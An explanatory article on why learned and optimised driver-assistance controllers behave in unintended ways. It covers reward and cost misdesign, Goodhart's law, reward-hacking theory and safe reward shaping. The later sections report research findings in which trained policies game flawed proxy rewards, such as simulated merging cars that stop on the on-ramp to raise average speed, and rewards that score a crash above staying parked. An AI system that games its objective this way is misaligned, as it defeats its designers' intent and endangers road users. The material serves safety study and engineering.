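# Unintended behaviour in learned and optimised driver-assistance control

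## How driver-assistance control is built and what counts as unintended behaviour

On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X heading south on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, moved left into the paved wedge between the main lanes and an exit ramp and hit the barrier at the end of it. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the US, concluded in *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) that the car steered there because of limitations in Tesla's Autopilot software, and that the driver did not correct it because a phone game had probably distracted them.

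Driver-assistance software, such as Autopilot, steers, accelerates or brakes a car while a human driver supervises. Engineers now produce much of this software by training it on data or by using an optimiser, an algorithm that adjusts numbers until a score stops improving. They choose the data and the score but do not specify the response to each stretch of road, and the car occasionally responds in a way nobody wanted even though nothing in it is broken.

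### Functions and automation levels

Car makers sell a small number of driver-assistance functions under many names. *Driver Assistance Technologies*, a guide for buyers from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, explains them. Lane centring uses a camera to follow the lane and steers continuously to keep the car in the middle. Lane keeping assistance acts only when the car is about to drift out of the lane, and nudges it back. Adaptive cruise control adjusts speed to hold a pre-set distance from the vehicle ahead. Automatic emergency braking acts only when a forward collision is imminent. It adds force if the driver is braking too gently, or brakes by itself if the driver is not braking.

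The usual way to rank such systems comes from SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the work of an engineering society, which has six levels. ISO (2022), the international standards body, sets out the division of labour as follows in its road-vehicle safety standard ISO 21448:

| Level | Name | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Taking over when the system cannot cope |
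|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system (one each) | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | A user ready to take over |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System, under all conditions |

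Adaptive cruise control alone is Level 1. Adding lane centring makes it Level 2, but the driver still has to watch the road. A level describes the feature in use, so one car can move between levels during a trip. It also describes the role that the design assigns to the driver. SAE points out that a driver who stops watching the road still has that role but is neglecting it.

The levels are not applied consistently. SAE excludes emergency braking and lane keeping assistance from them because these systems intervene only for a moment, whereas NHTSA gives emergency braking as an example of Level 0 and lane keeping as an example of Level 1. Manufacturers have also extended the labels. *On the road in the Mercedes CLA with Level 2++*, from heise online, describes Mercedes-Benz's newer system as "Level 2++", a grade that does not exist in the taxonomy. The plus signs advertise wider ability, but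 the driver must still supervise the system as at Level 2.

### The control loop

All of these functions run the same cycle many times a second. Cameras, and often radar, record the scene. Software estimates where the lane and the other vehicles are, picks a path and a speed, and turns them into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes. The car responds after a short delay, which varies between car models. According to comma.ai's *openpilot 0.10* (2025), the company's open-source driver-assistance system, openpilot, estimates the steering delay while the car is being driven. After the car has moved, the next camera image shows the road from its slightly different position.

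That last step makes control harder than prediction, because each command changes the input on which the next command depends. If the software leaves a car pointing half a degree away from the direction of the lane at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the car moves sideways at about 0.26 metres per second. With 0.85 metres between its wheels and the lane line, it reaches the line in a little over three seconds.

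An open-loop test feeds recorded driving to the software and compares its outputs with what the human driver did. The software's outputs do not affect the recorded car's path, so the half-degree error slightly reduces accuracy in each frame but never grows into a lane departure. A closed-loop test lets the software drive, in a simulator or on a road, so its errors affect where the car goes next.

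A model can therefore score well in open-loop tests and still drive badly. In *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*, Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) identify the mismatch between offline scores and driving performance as a frequent cause of unreliability, and describe a move towards closed-loop benchmarks. comma.ai had the same problem with a product. In *Autonomy*, Schäfer (2024), writing as the company's head of autonomy, reports that a model trained only to predict the most likely human path will drift out of the lane.

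### Four ways to obtain a control law

A car's policy, which control engineers call a "control law", is the function that turns what the car senses into steering and speed commands. There are four common ways to get one.

The oldest is to write it by hand. A simple rule for adaptive cruise control is

acceleration = k₁ × (gap − desired gap) + k₂ × (speed of car ahead − own speed)

where k₁ and k₂ are gains, numbers that an engineer tunes. Suppose the car is doing 30 metres per second, the desired gap is 45 metres and the real one 40, the car ahead is 2 metres per second slower, and the gains are 0.1 and 0.5. The rule then gives −0.5 − 1.0 = −1.5 metres per second squared, a moderate slowing. Low gains make a sluggish car and high ones make it overshoot or oscillate. The fixes in *openpilot 0.10* include a steering wheel that oscillated on the highway in some Hyundai models and overshoot at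 high speed in a Ford. Faults of this sort are annoying, but an engineer can trace them to a line of code and a number.

Model predictive control replaces the fixed rule with a small optimisation problem, which the computer solves afresh at every moment. It uses a model of how the car moves to predict the next few seconds under many possible command sequences, and looks for the sequence with the lowest cost. For steering, the cost might be

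J = Σ (a·eₖ² + b·θₖ² + c·(uₖ − uₖ₋₁)²)

summed over the predicted time steps k, where e is the distance from the desired path, θ the error in heading, u the steering command, and a, b and c are weights. The car carries out the first command of the best sequence, then the computer discards the rest and solves the problem again from the new position. A large a pulls the car back to its path quickly; a large c makes the steering smooth and slow to react. In older versions of openpilot a neural network predicted where a human would drive and a controller of this type found a feasible way to get there. It needed, in the words of *openpilot 0.10*, "careful tuning to be just the right amount of aggressive".

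In imitation learning, the developer collects recordings of human drivers and trains a neural network so that its commands are, on average over all the recorded moments, as close as possible to theirs. Nobody writes driving rules or a cost function. Xu and colleagues say the method avoids the work of designing rewards, but they list three weaknesses: demonstrations are often flawed and good ones are costly, errors compound once the car reaches positions the human drivers never got into, and rare dangerous events hardly appear in the data.

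Reinforcement learning does need a score. The policy drives, usually in a simulator, and receives a reward rₜ at each step, for instance a positive one for progress along the road and a negative one for a collision. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number slightly below one that makes later rewards count for less. The reward, like the cost J above, is an objective, meaning a number that an optimiser raises or lowers. Model predictive control optimises while the car is driving, looking a few seconds ahead with a model of the car that engineers can inspect. Reinforcement learning optimises beforehand and stores the result in the weights of a network, where it is much harder to inspect.

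### What products used in 2025 and 2026

Products in these two years mixed the methods. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, a comma.ai paper, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) write that most self-driving systems still rely on hand-coded perception outputs and engineered driving rules. They favour an "end-to-end" approach, in which one network is trained as a whole to turn camera images into a driving plan. Ashok Elluswamy, who heads Tesla's AI software, describes Tesla's approach as end-to-end and most other companies' as modular, according to Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. NVIDIA, whose software drives the American version of the Level 2 Mercedes-Benz CLA, combines an end-to-end network for ordinary driving with a parallel "classical safety stack", and extends that redundancy to sensing, planning and execution. In China, Mercedes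 works with the local company Momenta, heise online reports. These are all companies' descriptions of their own designs, and they give little detail.

openpilot is easier to follow because comma.ai publishes so much about it. Its steering has been end-to-end by default since July 2022. The 2025 release removed model predictive control from steering, and from speed control in an optional "Experimental" mode, while the "Chill" mode still followed the car ahead by a classical rule. In 2026 comma.ai's *openpilot 0.11* (2026) introduced a policy trained entirely inside a learned simulator, a neural network that generates the video the policy drives through. The policy learns to reproduce actions that the simulator network suggests, and that network learned from recorded driving, so this is still imitation learning at heart.

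Reinforcement learning has the least documented use in products. Schäfer judged in 2024 that its solutions were "in their infancy" and had had little practical success, though he expected that to change and wanted to use it for openpilot's low-level controllers. That is one company's view, now two years old, and larger developers may well use rewards somewhere in their training. In the openpilot he described, the learned model chose a trajectory and a conventional feedback controller followed it imperfectly, so part of the behaviour of a car with a "learned" policy can still come from hand-tuned gains.

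### What counts as unintended

Unintended behaviour is what driver-assistance software does when it works as built but not as its designers wanted. This definition excludes three things that often appear in the same crash reports.

One cause of unintended behaviour is a fault, such as a dead sensor, a corrupted memory cell or a programming error that makes the code depart from its design. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers these faults. ISO acknowledges that the shortcomings covered by ISO 21448 could also be considered systematic faults, but separates them for a practical reason. Engineers applying ISO 26262 assume that the intended function is safe and look for deviations from it, so they need different measures to find a flaw in the function itself.

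Driver misuse is also separate from unintended behaviour, and ISO divides it into direct and indirect misuse. Direct misuse can trigger dangerous behaviour, as when a driver switches on a highway feature in a city and the car does not react to a stop sign. Indirect misuse, such as falling asleep while using a Level 2 system, leaves nobody to correct a steering error but cannot cause one. The NTSB's finding of probable cause for the Mountain View crash named both the steering and the driver's inattention, but only the steering was the software's behaviour.

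The third exclusion is behaviour that the designers intended but others later judged wrong. If engineers let a car exceed the speed limit by a fixed margin and a regulator later forbids it, the decision was bad, but the car did what they meant it to do. A workable test is whether the designers would have called the behaviour a mistake if they had seen a recording of it before release. Outsiders rarely have the documents to apply this test to a commercial system, so many of their classifications are provisional.

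Software can also meet its written specification and still behave in a way nobody intended. ISO gives the example of adaptive cruise control that follows the car in front too closely because its specification of following distance is incomplete. Learned policies widen the gap between specification and intent, since the objective and the training data determine much of the behaviour that a specification used to define.

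### Where it comes from

Sometimes the objective is wrong. A designer has to express good driving as a number, and an optimiser may find a loophole, meaning behaviour that scores well but is not good driving. This can happen with both rewards and the costs used in model predictive control.

A policy can also learn a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right action in the training data without being the reason for it. Suppose drivers in the recordings usually brake near one type of overhead sign because queues form there. A network trained on those recordings may learn to brake for the sign. It would then appear to work where the sign and queues occur together, but it would brake needlessly at the sign on an empty road and could fail to brake for a queue with no sign above it.

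Other failures occur in situations that the rules or the data don't cover. ISO gives the example of an uncommon road sign that is missing from the specification, so the system cannot handle it. For a learned policy, the gap is in the recordings, and more driving closes it slowly because rare events make up so little of the added mileage.

Finally, parts that work well alone can fail together. ISO uses the term "multiple-point functional insufficiency" for a weakness in one element that causes harm only in combination with weaknesses in others. It also warns of clashes between functions, such as a parking brake that engages while the automation is driving. Xu and colleagues argue that errors build up across the interfaces of modular systems, and give this as one reason to train the whole system jointly. Joint training does not remove the problem, because the finished network still has to work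 with a steering motor, a driver and other traffic.

The four sources overlap. A situation missing from the training data often exposes a shortcut, because the cue the policy relied on no longer coincides with the real reason for the action, and the monitoring system meant to catch the error may also have gaps. Distinguishing the sources is still useful because they need different fixes. More data of the same kind will not correct a wrong objective, and a policy that was never trained on closed lanes will not learn to handle them from a better objective alone.

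### ISO 21448 and learned components

ISO 21448 is the main international standard for hazards that arise without any fault. It defines "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from gaps in the specification or limits on what the technology can do. The standard covers driving automation from Level 1 to Level 5 and emergency interventions such as automatic braking, but not long-established devices such as airbags and stability control.

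The standard describes a chain of causes, which ISO illustrates with an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle. The circumstances that lead to the mistake are the triggering condition. They activate a weakness in the system, here poor perception, and the car brakes hard on an open highway, which is the hazardous behaviour. Whether anyone gets hurt depends on the rest of the scene, such as whether a car is close behind, and on whether the people involved can regain control.

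Developers work through this chain in both directions, looking for hazards, triggering conditions and weaknesses, changing the design, and testing it against scenarios they know to be dangerous. They must also estimate the risk from scenarios they have not thought of, and keep monitoring the system after release. They set their own criterion for acceptable risk and must justify it. One suggestion is to compare the push from an unwanted lane-keeping intervention with a gust of side wind, which drivers are known to handle.

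ISO published the current edition, the first, in June 2022 to replace a preliminary specification from 2019. It is preparing a second edition and began studying a working draft on 3 July 2026.

Learned components are within its scope. ISO lists weaknesses of AI-based algorithms among the hazards covered, and singles out machine learning as a field where poor perception, fragile responses to changed inputs and unexpected decisions matter. The specific advice is in an annex. *Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025), from the self-driving truck developer Torc, points to a passage there on analysing the "off-line training process", which takes place before the software reaches a car. Training is the right place to look for bad objectives and shortcuts, but the annex is informative, meaning that it offers guidance and imposes no requirements.

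ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024) extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI elements in vehicles, with guidance on data sets, safety requirements for trained models, testing and monitoring in use. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026 and in October registered projects for its replacements, ISO 8800-1, on definitions, and ISO 8800-2, on general requirements. In the 2024 text, ISO considers it impossible at present to set detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk, because applications vary so much and the technology changes so fast. It instead asks each project to argue, with evidence, that its AI is safe enough.

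## What reward and cost functions ask a car to do

Before training a policy or starting a car, an engineer can find some loopholes in an objective by working out on paper which behaviour scores best. Even an objective with only two terms can produce a collision.

### A planner that clips an obstacle

Suppose an obstacle stands on the centre line of a lane, and a planner has to choose the distance y that the car should keep to one side of the line. On an empty road the designer wants the car near the centre, so the cost contains a·y². The designer also wants the car to clear obstacles, so the cost contains a penalty whenever y is below d = 1.5 metres, half the combined width of the car and the obstacle.

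If the penalty is linear, with weight w, the cost between 0 and 1.5 metres is

J(y) = a·y² + w·(d − y)

The cost is lowest where its slope, 2a·y − w, is zero, which is at y = w/(2a). With a = 1 and w = 2, this is at 1 metre. The cost there is 1 + 1 = 2, compared with 3 on the centre line and 2.25 at 1.5 metres, where the car would just miss the obstacle. The planner therefore steers to 1 metre and the car clips the obstacle by half a metre, even though the optimiser has correctly found the minimum cost.

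A heavier penalty fixes this. The optimum reaches 1.5 metres when w = 3, and any larger weight keeps the car there, because beyond 1.5 metres only the pull towards the centre remains. But the weight needed is 2ad, so it depends on the obstacle. If the next obstacle is a metre wider, d becomes 2 metres, but a weight of 3 still puts the car at 1.5 metres, so it again clips the obstacle by half a metre.

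Designers often square the penalty, because optimisers handle smooth functions more easily. The cost is then

J(y) = a·y² + w·(d − y)²

with slope 2a·y − 2w·(d − y), which is zero at y = w·d/(a + w). A weight of 9 gives 13.5/10 = 1.35 metres, 15 centimetres short. The overlap is a·d/(a + w), which shrinks as the weight grows (1.5 centimetres at w = 99) but is never zero. At y = 1.5 the squared penalty is flat while the centring term still has a slope of 3, so giving up a little clearance always lowers the cost.

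Another repair is to start the squared penalty at 1.67 metres instead of 1.5, which moves its optimum just past the obstacle. This does not help the linear penalty with weight 2, because its optimum does not depend on d. A hard constraint that forbids every y below 1.5 works with any weights, but the software then needs a rule for roads too narrow to satisfy it. Real planners score whole paths with many more terms, which makes this kind of trade-off harder to see.

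### Eight checks on published rewards

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) did similar arithmetic on 19 papers about reinforcement learning for driving, all of which described research projects rather than products. The team tried to reconstruct the whole reward function for ten of them, usually by writing to the researchers, because only one of the ten papers described its training problem thoroughly. They organised the review around eight checks, which they say apply equally to cost functions.

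| Check | How to apply it |
|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | Look for rewards for a manner of driving, with no argument that they leave the best policy unchanged |
| Preference order | Compare the scores of two trips that people would easily rank |
| Indifference point | Find the crash risk at which driving scores the same as staying parked |
| Learnable loopholes | Look for bad habits in trained policies and work out whether they raise the score |
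| Missing attributes | List the outcomes that matter, such as passenger comfort, and look for any without a term |
| Redundant attributes | Look for outcomes that two terms both count, such as damage to the car in a collision penalty and in a repair bill |
| Trial-and-error design | Ask whether the designers adjusted the reward until the policy drove well |
| Incomplete description | Look for the reward, the conditions that end a trip, the discount factor γ and the length of a time step |

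Failing any of the first four reveals a definite flaw, while failing one of the others is a warning.

Thirteen of the 19 papers clearly used reward shaping. For instance, they rewarded cars for overtaking or keeping their distance from other vehicles, or penalised them for leaving the lane centre, changing lanes or turning the steering wheel. The behaviour these rewards and penalties encourage usually goes with good driving but sometimes conflicts with it. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving over when a pedestrian behaves unpredictably. Of the ten rewards that the team studied closely, eight were shaped. None of those eight papers separated the shaping from the task reward, and only one discussed the drawbacks of shaping. It reported that its race car took poorer lines partly because the reward kept it to the middle of the track.

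A reward or cost function can have conflicting terms without being flawed. Knox and colleagues give the example of fuel cost and collisions. People care about both, and with the right weights, trading one against the other makes the trip better overall. But nobody values lane centring for its own sake, so an optimiser can improve the centring score while making the trip worse, as the planner in the obstacle example does.

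### Rewards that rank a crash above staying parked

The preference check compared a car that never leaves its parking place with one that drives well for half its trip and then crashes. Nine of the ten reconstructed rewards allowed the comparison, and seven of those nine gave the crashing car the higher score. Based on a less detailed review of the other nine papers, the team expected a similar proportion there.

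The reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator, gives 1 point for each metre of progress. By Knox and colleagues' account, it measures damage from 0 to 1 and multiplies it by 0.00002, so wrecking the car barely lowers the score. A car that crashes halfway along a 1 km trip scores 501, while one that stays parked scores 0. In another paper, CIRL, the car received its speed in km/h as points every tenth of a second and lost 100 points for hitting a vehicle. At 60 km/h, it earned those points back in less than two tenths of a second.

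Penalties for waiting can have the same effect. In one of the ten papers, Jianyu Chen and colleagues deducted 1 point per second to encourage quick trips and 10 points for a collision, which also ended the trip. A car stuck behind something it cannot pass then loses fewer points by hitting it than by waiting much longer than ten seconds. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) warn of this case and attribute it to the way designers add up separate terms. They also see a deeper conflict, because any reward for progress encourages the car to leave its safest position.

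Under all nine rewards, a completed trip scored higher than a crash, so an optimiser that could find a safe way to drive would select it. One of the seven rewards came from a racing game, where real-world safety is irrelevant. The ranking still matters when a policy might not complete the trip, because setting off then raises its expected score even if it is certain to crash halfway.

### How many crashes a reward tolerates

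The indifference check measures this tolerance. Let p be the probability that a trip succeeds. Driving and staying parked have the same expected score when

score(parked) = p × score(success) + (1 − p) × score(crash)

Suppose a reward function gives 10 for completing a 1 km trip, 0 for staying parked and −100 for crashing. If p is the probability of completing the trip, driving and staying parked have the same expected reward when 10p − 100(1 − p) = 0, so p = 100/110, or about 0.909. At that rate, the car completes ten trips for every crash. Those trips cover 10 km, and the crashed trip, which Knox and colleagues assume ends halfway, adds 0.5 km. Driving therefore has a higher expected reward than staying parked for any car that averages more than 10.5 km between crashes.

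The crash penalty of −100 matters only in proportion to the reward of 10. To raise the break-even distance to 100,000 km, the designer would need a crash penalty of about a million. Scoring a parked car at −5 instead of 0 lowers the break-even distance from 10.5 km to 6.8 km, even with the crash penalty unchanged.

Two of the nine rewards passed the preference check, but both failed the indifference check. One, for crossing intersections, broke even at one crash per 0.11 km. The other, from a project called LeTS-Drive, was the strictest of the nine and broke even at one crash per 1.02 km. (The appendix prints its crash score as −515.71, but only the formula's value of about −2,342 fits this result.) For comparison, the team estimated the crash rate of drunk 16- and 17-year-old American drivers by multiplying that age group's rate of police-reported crashes by 37. None of the nine rewards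 required safer driving than that, and the LeTS-Drive reward allowed crashes about 2,000 times as often.

The comparison is rough because simulated collisions may be milder than those reported to police, and because Knox and colleagues had to assume speeds and trip lengths for several papers. They also left out discounting, which most of the projects used in training. The trips in the two better papers were only about 20 and 40 metres long, and the break-even distance grows in proportion to trip length. But even if LeTS-Drive's scores applied to a 1 km trip, it would break even at about 26 km per crash, roughly one-eightieth of the drunk teenager's distance per crash.

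One objection to a realistic crash penalty is that it would prevent learning. A new policy crashes constantly, so staying still would score best, and a policy optimised to stay still would never learn to drive. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen and suggest two remedies. Developers can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or they can use leniency as temporary shaping, setting the penalty low at first and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. They point out that no single lenient value works throughout training anyway, because the penalty that deters crashes without stopping the car depends on how well the policy currently drives.

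Later work supports temporary shaping. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes an algorithm by Behboudian and colleagues that reduces the shaping during training so that by the end it no longer affects which policy is best. Knox and colleagues did not train a car this way, and list such a demonstration as future work. Their reply does establish that the final reward should favour staying parked over driving if the car crashes every ten kilometres.

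### Tuning a reward by trial and error

Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote down a weighted sum, trained a policy, watched it drive, and changed the weights or terms until they were satisfied. This may be why Knox and colleagues found no spectacular loopholes in the papers, since the teams would have changed the reward if they had seen the car driving in circles.

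However, this procedure fits the reward to the conditions of the trials. In the obstacle example, a designer who tested only the narrower obstacle would raise the weight to 3, see the car pass, and stop. Knox and colleagues add that the result also depends on the learning algorithm and the length of training. They suspect that designers usually train the final policy for longer than the trial versions, which could produce behaviour that nobody saw during tuning. Comparisons between algorithms also become less reliable, since the reward suits the one its designers used while adjusting it.

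"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" accepts two kinds of adjustment as legitimate. Designers may tune reward shaping by trial and error if they define it separately from the true reward. They may also change the true reward if watching the car teaches them something about what they want from it, but not just to make a bad result go away.

Choosing reward weights on principle is hard. Abouelazm and colleagues found that most designers add the terms together or weight them by hand, and that no paper they reviewed adjusted its reward to the driving context, such as weather or type of road. Even progress is difficult to define. Knox and colleagues compare a service that always drops passengers halfway with one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Both make the same average progress, but the researchers would much rather use the second.

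One way to avoid arbitrary weights is to express every outcome in money. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020, and Knox and colleagues suggest building on such figures. If a 1 km trip is worth $10 and a fatal crash costs only $11.6 million, the indifference formula gives one fatal crash per 1.16 million km. The unit is now meaningful, but the result still depends on the value assigned to a trip.

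Abouelazm and colleagues prefer rulebooks, which rank rules by priority instead of weighting them. If clearing obstacles ranks above centring, the planner chooses 1.5 metres whatever the numbers are. But a strict rule to minimise risk before considering progress would keep the car parked, so someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. In the same review, they doubt that people can carry out all eight checks by hand for a system as complex as a car, and they call for automatic ones.

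### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, quote the short form: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Distance from the lane centre is a fair measure of human driving because attentive drivers mostly stay near the middle, but it stops being one when an optimiser reduces it even where that makes the rest of the driving worse.

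*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) strictly defines how closely a substitute objective, or proxy, must agree with the true one to be safe. It calls a proxy "hackable" if it ranks any two policies in the opposite order to the true reward. In the paper's example, a robot cleans three rooms of equal value. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is safe because it never reverses the true order. If the proxy counts only the attic, it is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms.

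Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, a proxy that avoids every such reversal must rank policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two gives every policy the same score. The proof is short if a policy may toss a weighted coin before each trip. Take a policy B that scores highest on both rewards and a policy W that scores lowest on both. On the true reward, any other policy scores the same as a mixture that picks B with probability α and W otherwise. On the proxy, it scores the same as a mixture that picks B with probability β. If α and β differ, a mixture with a probability halfway between them scores higher than the policy on one reward and lower on the other, which is a reversal. Without reversals, α equals β for every policy, so the rankings are identical. They also extend the result to policies that cannot toss a coin at the start.

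No weighted sum of speed, lane position and collisions is likely to rank every possible way of driving correctly, so practically every driving reward is hackable in this sense. This is weak evidence about any particular car, because the reward may misrank only behaviour that no optimiser would ever reach. Skalse and colleagues call the definition "arguably too strict". When the set of policies is finite, there are always unhackable proxies that differ from the true reward.

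Karwowski and colleagues generated small artificial problems, such as grids and random networks of states, with random pairs of true and proxy rewards, and optimised the proxy with increasing force. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward was lower at full force than at some earlier point. This figure can't be used to estimate how often the same thing happens with driving rewards, which people design with a purpose, but the explanation also applies to them. A policy can be represented by how often it takes each action in each state. All the possible policies then form a solid with flat faces, and a reward is a direction in that space. Moving in the proxy's direction also improves the true reward at first, provided the angle between the two reward directions is below 90 degrees. When the path reaches a face, it has to continue along that face, and the new direction may reduce the true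 reward.

Karwowski and colleagues give a rule for stopping optimisation early enough to avoid the harm, which requires the designer to know a maximum angle between the proxy and true reward. They prove that the true reward will not have fallen by the stopping point. Stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the problem, and the guarantee no longer holds if the real angle is larger than the designer believed.

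Another approach is to limit how far the policy moves from known behaviour. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a base policy, such as a model of human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation r. Average traffic speed is such a proxy for short journeys, until simulated cars learn to raise it by blocking an on-ramp. They prove that

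true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

where both gains are relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of its reward, and χ² measures how much the situations and actions of the new policy differ from those of the base policy. With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, the square root is 0.6, so the proxy must improve by more than 0.6 before the formula guarantees any real gain. It guarantees nothing for a policy that does things the base policy never does.

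Laidlaw and colleagues show that a policy can choose nearly the same action as the base policy at each moment and still end up somewhere very different, much as a half-degree heading error eventually takes a car out of its lane. To use the theorem, a developer therefore has to compare where the two policies take the car, not just the actions they choose.

More capable optimisers do not remove the problem. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises results in which the effect of further optimisation depends on how common extreme values are. If they are more common in the proxy's errors than in the true goal, the highest-scoring behaviours get their scores mostly from errors, and further optimisation can make things worse. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable optimiser of a fixed, outcome-based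 proxy does worse than a policy chosen with no information, while a moderately capable one does well. The paper concerns systems far more capable than a lane-keeping controller. For a small planner like the one in the obstacle example, weaker optimisation is not a remedy, because the engineer wants the exact optimum and so has to correct the cost function.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

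Reward shaping persists because the true reward is often too rare to learn from. A car that gets points only on arrival may drive for a very long time before it receives any. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that helps without changing which policy is best. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to each step from s to the next state s′ the reward

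F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Over a trip of T steps the discounted extras add up to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), since every potential in between enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the final potential is zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. It depends on where the trip began and on nothing the car did afterwards, so all policies shift by the same amount and keep their order. Ng and colleagues also prove that any other extra reward of this kind can change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the task.

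Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the paper *Policy invariance under reward transformations* give a numerical example. Each step has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. The designer adds 3 for every step in the right direction and nothing for steps back. A step forward and a step back then earn 2 − 1 = 1, so moving back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal. A simulated bicycle that Randløv and Alstrøm trained in 1998 rode in circles for the same reason. If the designer instead uses a potential that rises by 3 per step, the step back loses an extra 3, so the round trip totals −2 and there is no longer an incentive to repeat it.

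Lane centring can take the same form. Let Φ be −2 times the distance from the centre in metres, and ignore discounting. A car that swings out 1.5 metres to pass an obstacle loses 3 points and gets 3 back when it returns. The detour leaves its total unchanged, whereas the a·y² term penalised every moment away from the centre. With γ = 0.99, the car loses 2.97 on the way out and then receives 0.03 for each step it stays there. These small rewards exactly make up for the discount on the points it later gets back. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes more generally that single steps in a loop may earn positive shaping reward even though the form is safe.

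The condition on the final state is easy to forget, but it strongly affects how crashes are scored. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states that the potential must be zero wherever a trip can end. CARLA's progress term is, apart from discounting, a difference in potential, with Φ equal to the metres covered. Because Φ is not set to zero at the end of a trip, a car that crashes halfway keeps its 500 points. Setting it to zero would remove those points in the last step, but it would also remove the 1,000 points of a car that arrived, so the designer would have to add a separate reward for arriving.

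The guarantee covers the ranking of policies but not the course of learning. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) shows this on a grid with lava squares that end the trip, using a potential that becomes more negative with distance from the goal. Halfway to the goal, the best ordinary step earns a shaping reward of at most 0.12, while stepping into the lava earns 0.5 because the negative potential jumps to zero when the trip ends. Over the whole trip, the shaping rewards add up to the same total whether the learner dies or arrives, so only the task reward separates the two outcomes. But a learner that has not yet seen the task reward still gets a large immediate bonus for stepping into the lava.

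Safe shaping also preserves any flaws in the underlying reward. If that reward scores a crash above staying parked, the shaped reward will too. Safe shaping may be useful partly because it is easier to tune. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports that, in tests on a humanoid robot, it led to only marginally faster learning than ordinary shaping but was much less sensitive to the size of the shaping terms. Rewards written by language models usually lack safe shaping's guarantee. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) acknowledges that its own generated rewards lack it, and warns that bonuses given at every step can favour longer trips or delay the end of the task.

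## Simulator experiments on driving policies trained by reward

An engineer can work out by analysis which behaviour an objective favours, but training may not produce that behaviour. It might instead produce a harmless one that scores slightly lower. To test this, researchers train policies on a flawed objective in a simulator and evaluate them with a second measure that was not used in training.

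### A merging car that stops on the ramp

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained a driving policy in a simulation of cars joining a highway from an on-ramp. A standard model of human driving controlled most of the cars. The policy set the acceleration of the others, using only their positions and speeds and those of the cars directly ahead and behind. The researchers wanted short commutes with little acceleration. Their proxy reward replaced commute time with average speed, which seems equivalent.

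Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic a little, while larger ones learned to stop on the ramp and stay there. Suppose 19 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp, each with 1 km to go. If the car on the ramp merges and everyone drives at 25 metres per second, the average trip takes 40 seconds. If it stops, the other 19 can drive at 30 metres per second, which raises the average speed of all 20 cars to 28.5 metres per second. But in a simulation lasting 300 seconds, the average trip then takes at least 46.7 seconds, because the stopped car waits the whole time.

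As the networks grew, the proxy reward rose and the true reward fell, with an abrupt change at one size. Pan and colleagues tried nine proxies in four settings: traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. Five of the nine lowered the true reward, four of them suddenly. Four of the nine proxies were for traffic, and three of those lowered the true reward. In the traffic simulation, letting the policy choose its acceleration in finer steps also lowered the true reward, while the proxy reward stayed roughly constant.

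In the merging task, the proxy and the true reward were negatively correlated, so checking their correlation would have given a warning. This was the only such case, and policies exploited other proxies that had a clearly positive correlation with the true reward. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. In the merging task, two of their three detectors scored 53% and 55%, little better than the 50% expected from guessing, and the third scored 71%.

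These results support Knox and colleagues' concern that a reward tuned on short trial runs may fail in the final training. They do not show the size at which a driving network becomes dangerous, since the trusted policy for merging had a single hidden layer of four units, far smaller than any network in a car.

### Refining a model that already drives

Pan and colleagues trained their policies from scratch. By 2026, reinforcement learning for driving usually starts from a network that already imitates human drivers. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys this practice. Imitation measures how close a path is to the recorded one, whereas a reward can distinguish between two equally close paths when only one involves pointless hard braking.

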